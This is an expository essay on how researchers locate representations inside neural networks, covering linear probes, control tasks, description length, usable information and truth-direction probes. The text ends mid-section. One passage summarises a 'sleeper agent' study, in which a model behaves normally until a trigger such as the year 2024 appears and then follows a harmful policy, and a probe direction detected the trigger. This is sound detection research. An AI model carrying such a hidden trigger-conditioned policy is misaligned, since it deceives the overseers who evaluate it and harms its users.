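# Finding what carries information inside a neural network: probes, activation analysis and the test of a genuine representation

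## What a representational vehicle is, and where one could be in a network

In philosophy and cognitive science, a representational vehicle is the physical thing that does the representing, and its content is what it represents. In a printed notice that reads "The bridge is closed", the vehicle is the ink, which has physical properties such as shape, colour and thickness. The content is that the bridge is closed, and the notice is true or false depending on whether it is. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, starts from the observation that ink marks and vibrations in the air are ordinary physical things with causes and effects, yet some of them can be true or false.

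Vehicle and content can vary separately. Someone could scratch the same sentence in sand or store it in silicon, which Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* treats as different media, without changing its content. The same shapes could also mean something else in another language, or nothing. But it is the vehicle that causes behaviour. A driver turns round at the notice because light bounced off the ink and reached the driver's eyes. Egan's *How to think about mental content* accordingly describes a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and is responsible for producing behaviour.

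An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure sets by repeated small corrections. Researchers often say that a trained network represents something, for example that an image classifier represents fur or that a language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular. If that is true, some pattern in the numbers the computer holds must be the vehicle, meaning the thing that carries the representation. Nobody designed or labelled these patterns, so researchers have to find them by experiment.

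Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, use the word "feature" both for parts of a network and for parts of the things it represents. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from two influential papers. One of these papers describes weights that connect features to each other, which makes features parts of a network, but it also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are parts of dogs. The two meanings lead to different research questions. One is what a network represents (dogs, or only fluffy things?), and the other is which part of it does the representing.

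### Loose and strict senses of "representation"

The word "representation" is ambiguous too. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that in machine learning it often means any internal state of a network. In this loose sense, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) explain in *Use and usability*, any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of that data. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. Engineers have good reasons to use the word this way, since it lets them compare and reshape internal states without first settling a philosophical dispute. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept the usage for that purpose, but object when researchers measure representations in the loose sense and then draw conclusions that need a stricter one, such as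 that different models are converging on the structure of reality.

In the stricter sense, common in cognitive science, a representation helps to explain what a system does. In Harding's imaginary example, BERT, a language model trained in this case to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. If this is right, the model would have accepted the sentence had its internal state marked the word as a noun, and one could test this prediction. A correlation between internal states and parts of speech does not by itself support such a prediction.

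Tree rings show the difference between the two senses. An onlooker can learn a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree reads them (Martínez, 2025, *Mental Representation*). The age is decodable, meaning that an outside reader can predict it, but the tree doesn't use it. Researchers who study networks are also onlookers, so they risk finding information that the network doesn't use.

The loose sense also doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet its states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's, so by the loose standard there is no error. Baker and colleagues also describe an intermediate sense, in which a representation is information that a system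 could use, because it is relevant to the system's goals or is in a format that later stages could use. They decline to rank the senses and say that each suits different projects. That seems fair, but anyone who explains a network's behavior by what it represented is committed to the strict sense.

Shea accepts that a complete causal account of a system's inner workings, such as a description of a network's arithmetic, need not mention content. But Shea thinks content helps explain how those workings connect with the outside world and so perform a task there. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues that artificial networks have states that warrant this kind of explanation.

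### The parts of a network

A network consists of simple units, called neurons, and connections between them. Each connection has a strength, or weight, and learning changes the weights. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a neuron with three incoming numbers the calculation is

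activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

where the x's are the incoming numbers and the w's are the weights. The result is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. Neurons that work side by side on the same incoming numbers form a layer, and the layers between input and output are hidden layers.

For each input, the activations of a layer with n neurons form a list of n numbers, which is a point in an n-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. A direction is a line through this space, given by a list of n numbers v, scaled to length one. The position of a point h along that line is the weighted sum v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ. A single neuron is the special case in which one entry of v is 1 and the rest are 0. A subspace is a flat region spanned by several directions, as a sheet of card held through the middle of a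 room is spanned by two.

Ablation means removing part of a network's internal activity to see how its output changes. An experimenter might set a neuron's activation to zero, or subtract the component of a layer's activations along one direction.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so that the stream at any point is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron")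 work on each token separately:

new x = x + W_out f(W_in x)

Here x is the residual stream, W_in and W_out are tables of weights, and f is the nonlinear function. The numbers in f(W_in x) are the activations of the MLP's hidden units. In a transformer, "neuron" means one of these units.

The entries of the residual stream are not called neurons here because no individual entry has special standing. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every weight matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. MLP neurons do have special standing, because the activation function f acts on each of them separately and a rotation would generally change the result.

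Space in the stream is also tight. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model about a hundred times as many neurons have contributed to the stream as it has dimensions to hold their output. (One proposed answer is superposition, the storage of extra features along directions that overlap slightly.)

### Candidate vehicles

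Martínez notes that philosophers use "vehicle" for a potential carrier of content, without having to decide whether it carries any. Networks contain several kinds of candidate, and Harding adds a caution about all those made of activations. An observer can learn nothing from one activation on one input alone, just as with a single reading from an unmarked dial. The observer has to compare it with the activations that other inputs produce. Harding therefore takes the vehicle to be the whole pattern of activations over the inputs that make up a task.

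The simplest candidate is a single neuron, which is easy to locate and switch off. However, many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues conclude in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers. Neurons remain a candidate, though, because Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionaries that researchers had turned to as a replacement for neurons.

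A group of neurons can carry information that no single neuron in the group carries. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a hand-built network in which one neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), where each input is 0 or 1. The two inputs are equal exactly when both neurons are at zero. Either neuron alone can be at zero when the inputs differ, so the vehicle for "these are the same" is the pair.

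Trained networks are seldom so neat. Geiger and colleagues describe one that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. No grouping of its hidden neurons lined up with the steps of the algorithm psychologists had proposed for the task, but rotating the hidden layer's activation space was enough to reveal those steps.

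That result favours directions and subspaces over neurons. The idea that networks represent concepts as linear structures goes back to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky in 1986, and much of the work on language models assumes it. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no pretrained large language model in which a variable of an algorithm took a nonlinear form. Most of the searches used linear tools, however, which weakens the support this gives to the idea.

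Content might instead belong to a region of activation space, so that any point inside the region counts as "dog". Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, urged theorists to be explicit about what kind of thing bears content in a network, and proposed a similar vehicle, sets of points in the space of a group of neurons. Distance from the origin can matter as well. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to repeat strings of symbols. They found "onion" representations, in which direction encodes the symbol and order of magnitude encodes its place in the string, so direction alone would give only part of the content. The vehicle for a smoothly varying quantity could be a manifold, such as a curve or a curved surface. An October 2025 study in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* examines this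 sort of geometry in a language model's counting task.

Some proposed vehicles in the brain are patterns over time, such as the synchronised firing of many neurons. The counterpart in an artificial network would be a sequence of states across the steps of a recurrent network or the layers of a transformer. An experimenter who examines one layer at a time could miss such a vehicle.

Connection weights are another candidate. Steiner includes patterns of synaptic connections among the possible vehicles in a brain, and *How do Connectionist Networks Compute* bases its account of network computation on the ability of connection weights to represent. But weights stay the same whatever the input, so they carry no information about what varies between inputs, such as whether the current sentence has a plural subject. They might hold standing knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France.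 An experimenter would have to look for it by changing the weights or by comparing networks with different weights.

There may be no single right candidate. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is only one correct way to divide a network. They compare it to a living thing, which biologists describe as organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain. This pluralism is plausible, but it does not make all candidates equally good, because experiments can count against the claim that a particular vehicle carries a particular content.

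### Three tests

Harding sets out three criteria for judging such a proposal, all of them conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse:

- **Information:** the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property on some input.

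She offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

### A toy network

A network small enough to check by hand shows why the choice of candidate matters. It has two inputs, a and b, each of which is either +1 or −1. It has a hidden layer of two neurons and a single output, and to keep the arithmetic visible it has no nonlinear function. The hidden activations are

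h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b

and the output is half their sum:

(h₁ + h₂)/2 = ((a + b) + (a − b))/2 = a

The network's whole task, in other words, is to report a. There are only four possible inputs.

| a | b | h₁ = a + b | h₂ = a − b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose an observer can see only h₁. A value of 2 means that both inputs are +1, and −2 means that both are −1. A value of 0 means that the inputs differ, but the observer cannot tell which is positive. If the four cases are equally likely, the observer knows a in half of them and has to guess in the other half, and so is right about a three times in four on average. The same is true for b.

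The second neuron is also ambiguous. When h₂ is 0, the inputs are equal, but they could both be +1 or both be −1, so overall the observer again names either input correctly three times in four. Neither neuron alone is enough to identify a or b every time, although the output always equals a.

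## Probes: training a classifier to read activations

Read together, the two hidden neurons of the toy network do identify b. Half of h₁ minus half of h₂ gives

h₁/2 − h₂/2 = (a + b)/2 − (a − b)/2 = b

so the weights w = (1/2, −1/2) recover b on all four inputs. An observer can therefore read b from the hidden layer without a single mistake, although the network outputs only a and does nothing with b.

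Nobody knows such weights in advance for a trained network. A probe is a small classifier that learns them from examples while the network stays fixed. Harding defines a probe more generally, as any function that takes a system's activations and gives a probability for each possible label.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations carry information about grammatical number. They collect several thousand sentences and label each one 1 if its subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. They then run the sentences through the model and record the residual stream at one token, such as the last, after every layer. This gives one list of activations h for each sentence at each layer. For each layer separately, they fit the formula

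p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b₀)

Here w·h is the weighted sum w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ, b₀ is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. This method is logistic regression. The probe divides activation space in two with a flat boundary, and w is perpendicular to it.

Training adjusts w and b₀ to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p for the correct labels. The language model's weights stay fixed, because changing them could add information to the activations that wasn't already there. For a property with more than two values, such as part of speech, the probe has a separate set of weights for each value. Some researchers replace the linear function with a small MLP, which can also detect a property when a flat boundary can't separate its values.

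The researcher then measures accuracy on held-out sentences, which were not used to fit the probe. This is essential because a layer may have thousands of dimensions, and a linear probe in n dimensions can fit almost any labelling of n + 1 points, even a random one. It also helps to know the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If nine subjects in ten are singular, always answering "singular" is right 90% of the time.

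Finally, the researcher plots held-out accuracy against layer to see roughly where in the network a property becomes easy to read. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes at every layer of two small language models and noted where the probe's score for positive examples rose most in a single step. In Gemma-2-2B this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness, while in Llama-3.2-1B it was layer 14 for toxicity and layer 1 for truthfulness. They call this layer the "belief point", but the name overstates what they measured, which is a jump in the score of an outside classifier.

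Researchers also use probes to track how a model changes during training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of two Pythia language models at 19 points during training, for 12 properties ranging from word frequency to the broad meaning of verbs. Probe performance usually climbed and then levelled off. They also measured how strongly the model's prediction error depended on activity in the subspace each probe had found, relative to the same measure for a probe trained on random labels. This relative dependence first peaked before the steepest rise in probe performance for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger, and for some properties it peaked several times. The model's dependence on a subspace can therefore change considerably while probe accuracy stays flat.

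### Logistic regression and the difference of means

A simpler way to get a direction is to average the activations in each class and subtract one average from the other:

w = (mean of h where y = 1) − (mean of h where y = 0)

The researcher then scores a new input by w·h and sets the threshold halfway between the two classes' average scores. In the toy network, the average hidden state is (1, −1) when b is +1 and (−1, 1) when b is −1. The difference is (2, −2), which points the same way as (1/2, −1/2), so the two methods find the same direction.

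They can come apart when the labelled property goes together with something else in the sample. Imagine eight inputs to the toy network, in six of which a and b happen to be equal, with both equal cases and both unequal cases balanced. The difference of means is now (3, −1), and the score works out as

3h₁ − h₂ = 3(a + b) − (a − b) = 2a + 4b

This still has the same sign as b on every input, so the accuracy is perfect, but the direction also includes some of a. With logistic regression, when a flat boundary can separate the classes completely, continued training moves the classifier towards the boundary with the widest margin. In this case that gives the direction (1, −1) and a score that depends on b alone, whatever the proportions in the sample. However, the freedom to adjust the direction also lets logistic regression fit small accidental regularities in a limited set of examples. The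 difference of means lacks that freedom and needs very little data.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a success of the simpler method on a "sleeper agent". This is a model that behaves normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in its input, and then follows a harmful policy. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues computed the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of short dialogues, one where the model's reply to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous was "yes", and one where it was "no". None of the dialogues contained the trigger, but the resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input scored higher than a random untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

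MacDiarmid and colleagues themselves suggested that the detector worked because triggered and untriggered activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. That may be good enough for a safety monitor, but it makes the detector's success poor evidence that its direction represents danger.

### Origins in brain imaging

Neuroscientists were training classifiers on brain activity well before anyone did so with language models. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers used to average the signal over a whole region to see whether it rose during a task, which discarded the pattern within the region. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues instead split their recordings in half and checked whether the patterns for one kind of object resembled each other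 more than they resembled the patterns for other kinds.

Studies of patterns in brain activity found information where the older method had shown none. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) recounts that Haxby and colleagues could pick out faces from activity in the visual system even after they excluded the "fusiform face area", the region that researchers had thought was specialised for faces. Poldrack describes the converse finding, that patterns inside this area distinguished cats, scissors and chairs. Later studies mostly used linear classifiers. They treated each voxel as one dimension, trained the classifier on part of the data and tested it on the rest. Probes are fitted in the same way, with neurons in place of voxels.

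Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to the layers of deep computer vision networks and named the method. They observed that the classes became easier to separate with a linear classifier at each deeper layer. They attributed this to the network's design, in which the last layer has to separate the classes linearly and this requirement indirectly shapes the earlier layers. Two other groups introduced linear probes for language networks at about the same time, and by 2019 researchers had catalogued many linguistic properties that a classifier could read from activations.

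### Control tasks

Alain and Bengio suggested thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points in a network to take readings. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared them instead to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. A probe with enough capacity and training data could learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input, so its accuracy might reflect what the probe learned rather than how the network organises information.

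Part-of-speech tagging shows how this could happen. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could do well by recognising each word and looking up the tag it had in the training data. To find out how well a probe can do this, Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and attached that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Walk" might always be a preposition. Nothing about grammar helps with such a task, and a probe can learn it only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined selectivity as

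selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 that has a layer of word vectors followed by two layers that take context into account. These are the results for its first contextual layer:

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
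| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. The large MLP does nearly as well on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that the layer has organised words by part of speech. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 lowers its accuracy on real tags by a tenth of a percentage point and makes it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way of constraining probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

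The results were less clear for grammatical structure, where the probe had to find the word on which each word depends. A large MLP reached 92.3%, against 89.0% for the simplest probe, but scored 93.0% on the corresponding control task, for a selectivity of −0.7. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, an MLP remained the most accurate. Simpler probes may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, in which case always using the most selective probe would mean missing it.

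Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe that works by looking up each word's label. This explanation is plausible, but the argument is indirect. The second layer's lower control score means that word identity is harder to read from it, which does not show that the layer represents grammar better.

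An untrained network is another useful baseline. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word vectors but passed them through a contextual layer with random weights. A linear probe on the output was still 96.3% accurate, 0.3 points below a probe on the trained model's second layer. Random weights scramble information about a word and its neighbours without destroying it, so a probe can often undo the scrambling. Without this comparison, high accuracy may reflect information in the inputs rather than what the network learned.

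Control tasks have drawn criticism too. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, ask why a researcher should penalise memorisation, since learning words partly means memorising them. They also note that a look-up table with no learned parameters would be the best possible solution to a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that reads a model's information by prompting it. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. Because of this conflict, the paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. The doubt seems right, since a probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the activations reveal which word is present.

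Researchers still use control tasks, usually alongside other checks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original method for part-of-speech tags, and Wang and colleagues report selectivity instead of raw accuracy for all 12 of their properties. Other work adapts control tasks to shortcuts unrelated to words. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives every state at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position cannot distinguish them. All 50 main probes beat this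 second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

### Description length

A control task gives researchers a second number to report alongside a probe's accuracy. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed replacing accuracy with a measure that also accounts for the effort needed to achieve it.

They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the activations. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If there are 45 equally likely tags, each label takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9, the label takes only −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe at first, so the total has to include the bits needed to get it to him.

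One method, the online code, lets Bob train the same probe himself. Alice sends a first small block of labels without compression. Both of them train a probe on it, and Alice uses that probe to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. The sum runs over all the blocks after the first. If the probe catches on after a few examples, later blocks are cheap and the code is short.

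The other method, the variational code, counts the size of the probe directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and E is the average over probes drawn from β. The first term measures how far β has moved from α, and equals the number of bits needed to describe the probe. The second is the average number of bits needed to send the labels using the probe.

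Voita and Titov tried this on ELMo with real part-of-speech tags and with Hewitt and Liang's random ones. The lengths below come from the variational code. Uncompressed, the labels take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Length, real tags (kilobits) | Length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
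| First contextual | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| Second contextual | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

For the word vectors, accuracy is higher on the random tags than on the real ones, so accuracy ranks them in the wrong order. Description length ranks them correctly because the probe for random tags has to be much larger. Voita and Titov repeated the test on this layer with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The online code gave similar results, although it measures how much data a probe needs rather than the probe's size.

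The method also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment, probes for part of speech were 97.8% accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer and 95.7% accurate when that layer had random weights. The online code took 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the random one, compared with 462 for the word vectors alone. Even a random layer shortens the code considerably because it mixes in some context, but training makes the tags much easier to extract.

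Description length seems to be the better measure of how readily a classifier can learn a property from activations, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the property. In the toy network, the rule for b is as simple as the rule for a. A probe would learn either from a handful of examples, so b would also have a very short code.

### Total information and usable information

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether a probe finds linguistic structure in the activations or just learns the task. Pimentel and colleagues think this is a false choice. They define the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between a property T and a representation R,

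I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The second term is hard to compute, but a probe's cross-entropy can never be smaller than it. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the better the probe, the closer the bound. On this view one should always choose the most accurate probe available, however complex.

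The trouble comes with the next step. The activations are a function of the input sentence S, and a basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that no function of S can carry more information about T than S itself does:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations determine the sentence, so no information is lost either and the two quantities are equal. A perfect probe would therefore give the same answer for every such network, trained or untrained, and that answer would be a fact about language. The toy network meets this condition because a = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/2, so its hidden layer carries the same information as its input.

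Pimentel and colleagues set aside the limited precision with which computers store numbers, so their argument applies less cleanly to real networks. It still rules out a common description of probes, in which a network adds linguistic knowledge to its input layer by layer and a probe measures how much a layer contains.

Pimentel and colleagues used large MLP probes to compare a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Probing fastText reduced it to 0.39 bits, and probing BERT reduced it to 0.23. BERT did better than fastText on part of speech in only five of the languages, and its largest advantage on grammatical relations, which depend more on context, was 12%. In Turkish, BERT did slightly worse on part of speech. This should be impossible with perfect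 probes, since one can in principle recover the word from BERT's activations and look up its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to limited training data, and they conclude that research should concentrate on how easy information is to extract.

One way to make this precise comes from Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their motivating case is an encrypted military message. In Shannon's sense it carries a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but it is of no use to a reader who cannot break the code. They therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

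I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V achieves given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest achieved given an empty input. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, the difference is how much the best linear probe lowers cross-entropy compared with the best guess made without the activations.

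Processing can increase usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives decryption as an example, and *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not break the data-processing inequality, because processing makes existing information easier to use without adding any. Suppose we want to know whether the toy network's two inputs, a and b, are equal. The inputs determine the answer, so they carry one bit of information about it. But a linear reader of a and b gets zero bits, because it minimizes cross-entropy by giving each answer a probability of one half on every input. Now add a unit that computes |a + b|, which two ReLU neurons can do. Its value is 2 when the inputs are equal and 0 when they differ, so a linear reader can answer correctly every time. The added unit raises usable information from zero bits to one, while the total stays at one.

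This is a good reply to Pimentel and colleagues, and it gives accuracy curves a sensible meaning. When a linear probe improves from one layer to the next, the network has put information into a form that a linear reader can use. But as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out, how much information is usable depends on the reader as well as on the representation. A researcher who chooses linear probes therefore needs a reason to care about what linear readers can use.

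A linear probe is a reasonable choice because every neuron in the next layer also begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. The probe therefore shows what a single later neuron could pick up with suitable weights. But the network's neurons have the weights that training gave them. In the toy network, a linear reader can use b, but the output unit, whose weights are (1/2, 1/2), does not.

### The decoder's dictum

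Ritchie and colleagues discuss the same gap in neuroscience. They argue against the "decoder's dictum", the principle that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence about what the pattern represents, and conclude that it is false. They quote versions of the dictum from some of the field's leading researchers. *Canonical template tracking*, a later methods paper, still treats above-chance decoding as informative about the content of brain representations.

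They rely only on something close to Harding's criteria of information and use, not on a demanding theory of representation. They also take the case for the dictum seriously. If the brain stores information in patterns across many neurons, later neurons must be able to read those patterns, and they plausibly do so by adding up weighted inputs, as a linear classifier does. A linear classifier would then be a fair stand-in for the brain's own reading, and whatever it could decode would be in a form the brain could use.

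The weak point is treating a linear classifier as a stand-in for the brain's own readout. Neuroscientists already distrust nonlinear classifiers because they are powerful enough to extract information that the brain could not. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are greedy too, in that they use any difference between two conditions that a weighted sum can detect, whether or not the brain reads the pattern that way.

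Their best evidence comes from brain areas that scientists understand fairly well from other work. Most cells in the visual area MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion at all. Yet one fMRI study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT+. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would put them in the wrong order. The difference appears to come from a bias in how voxels respond to direction, which is present in V1 but not in MT+.

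A classifier can also fail to decode information that is present. In macaque monkeys, single-cell recordings show that certain areas strongly represent face identity, but Julien Dubois and colleagues could not decode identity from fMRI patterns in those areas. The classifier may be the wrong kind, or the measurements may be too coarse.

Ritchie and colleagues think that linking decoding to behaviour provides useful evidence but is not enough to rescue the dictum. Mark Williams and colleagues could decode the category of a shape from two visual areas, but in only one of them did this depend on whether the person then answered correctly. That suggests that only this area's information guided the answer. Ritchie and colleagues object that an area can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses, even if the brain never reads it from that area. They would prefer a psychological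 model that connects the geometry of neural activity to behaviour. In some experiments, for example, people classified a picture faster when its neural pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary, though Ritchie and colleagues consider even these results promising but not conclusive.

Only some of these problems carry over to artificial networks. An fMRI voxel is a blurred measurement of a great many cells, whereas a researcher can record every activation in a network exactly. But even with exact measurements, a classifier can use any information that predicts the label, whether or not the network uses it. In the toy network, a linear classifier perfectly decodes information that the network does not use.

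It can also be unclear what a probe is detecting. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. They suspect that the MLP found separate signs of plurality and of being a name and combined them. If so, the probe created the combined category rather than reading it from ELMo.

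Barez and colleagues set similar limits on probing in current work on language models. They recommend probes for checking whether activations contain sensitive information, comparing layers and suggesting hypotheses, but not for showing that a model uses what the probe finds. They also warn against treating a low score as proof that the information is absent. They advise keeping probes as simple as possible, reporting control tasks, repeating the fit with different random seeds and data, and then intervening on the model to test any claim that it uses the information.

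Palit and colleagues ran such a test on their toxicity probe by removing the internal features that contributed to the probe's score but not to the model's choice of next token. In Gemma-2-2B, the average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the model's most likely next token did not change on any prompt. When they removed the features that contributed only to the next token, the token changed on every prompt and the probe's score barely moved. The next token is a narrow measure of behaviour, and information about toxicity might still affect later parts of a reply. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token on a quarter of the prompts.

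## A worked case: the search for a truth direction

A probe can also detect a different property from the one intended. It is trained only to match the labels, and in a limited set of examples several properties may match the same labels. The effort to build a lie detector for language models shows how hard this problem is to avoid.

Language models sometimes output falsehoods, for example by repeating misconceptions common in human writing. A model's activations might still distinguish true statements from false ones. If they did so along one direction in activation space, a linear probe could read this "truth direction" even when the model's output was false.

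### Probes trained on labelled statements

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell fitted probes to a language model's activations on about 6,000 statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). Their probe was an MLP with three hidden layers. The statements covered six topics. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on the sixth so that the probe would not depend on any particular subject.

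Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the experiment with LLaMA 30B, a larger model from Meta. Accuracy on held-out topics ranged from 69% to 97%. They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the accuracies for probes on the fourth-last layer:

| Topic | Original statements (%) | Negated statements (%) | Negated statements, after further training (%) |
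|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Companies | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |

The further training included the original version of every test statement, as well as negated statements from the other topic, but the probes still did only a little better than chance.

An accuracy of 37% is well below chance, so the probe was picking up something whose relation to truth tends to reverse when a sentence contains "not". It may have been tracking how closely the words are associated. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" are as closely associated in the false negation as in the true sentence.

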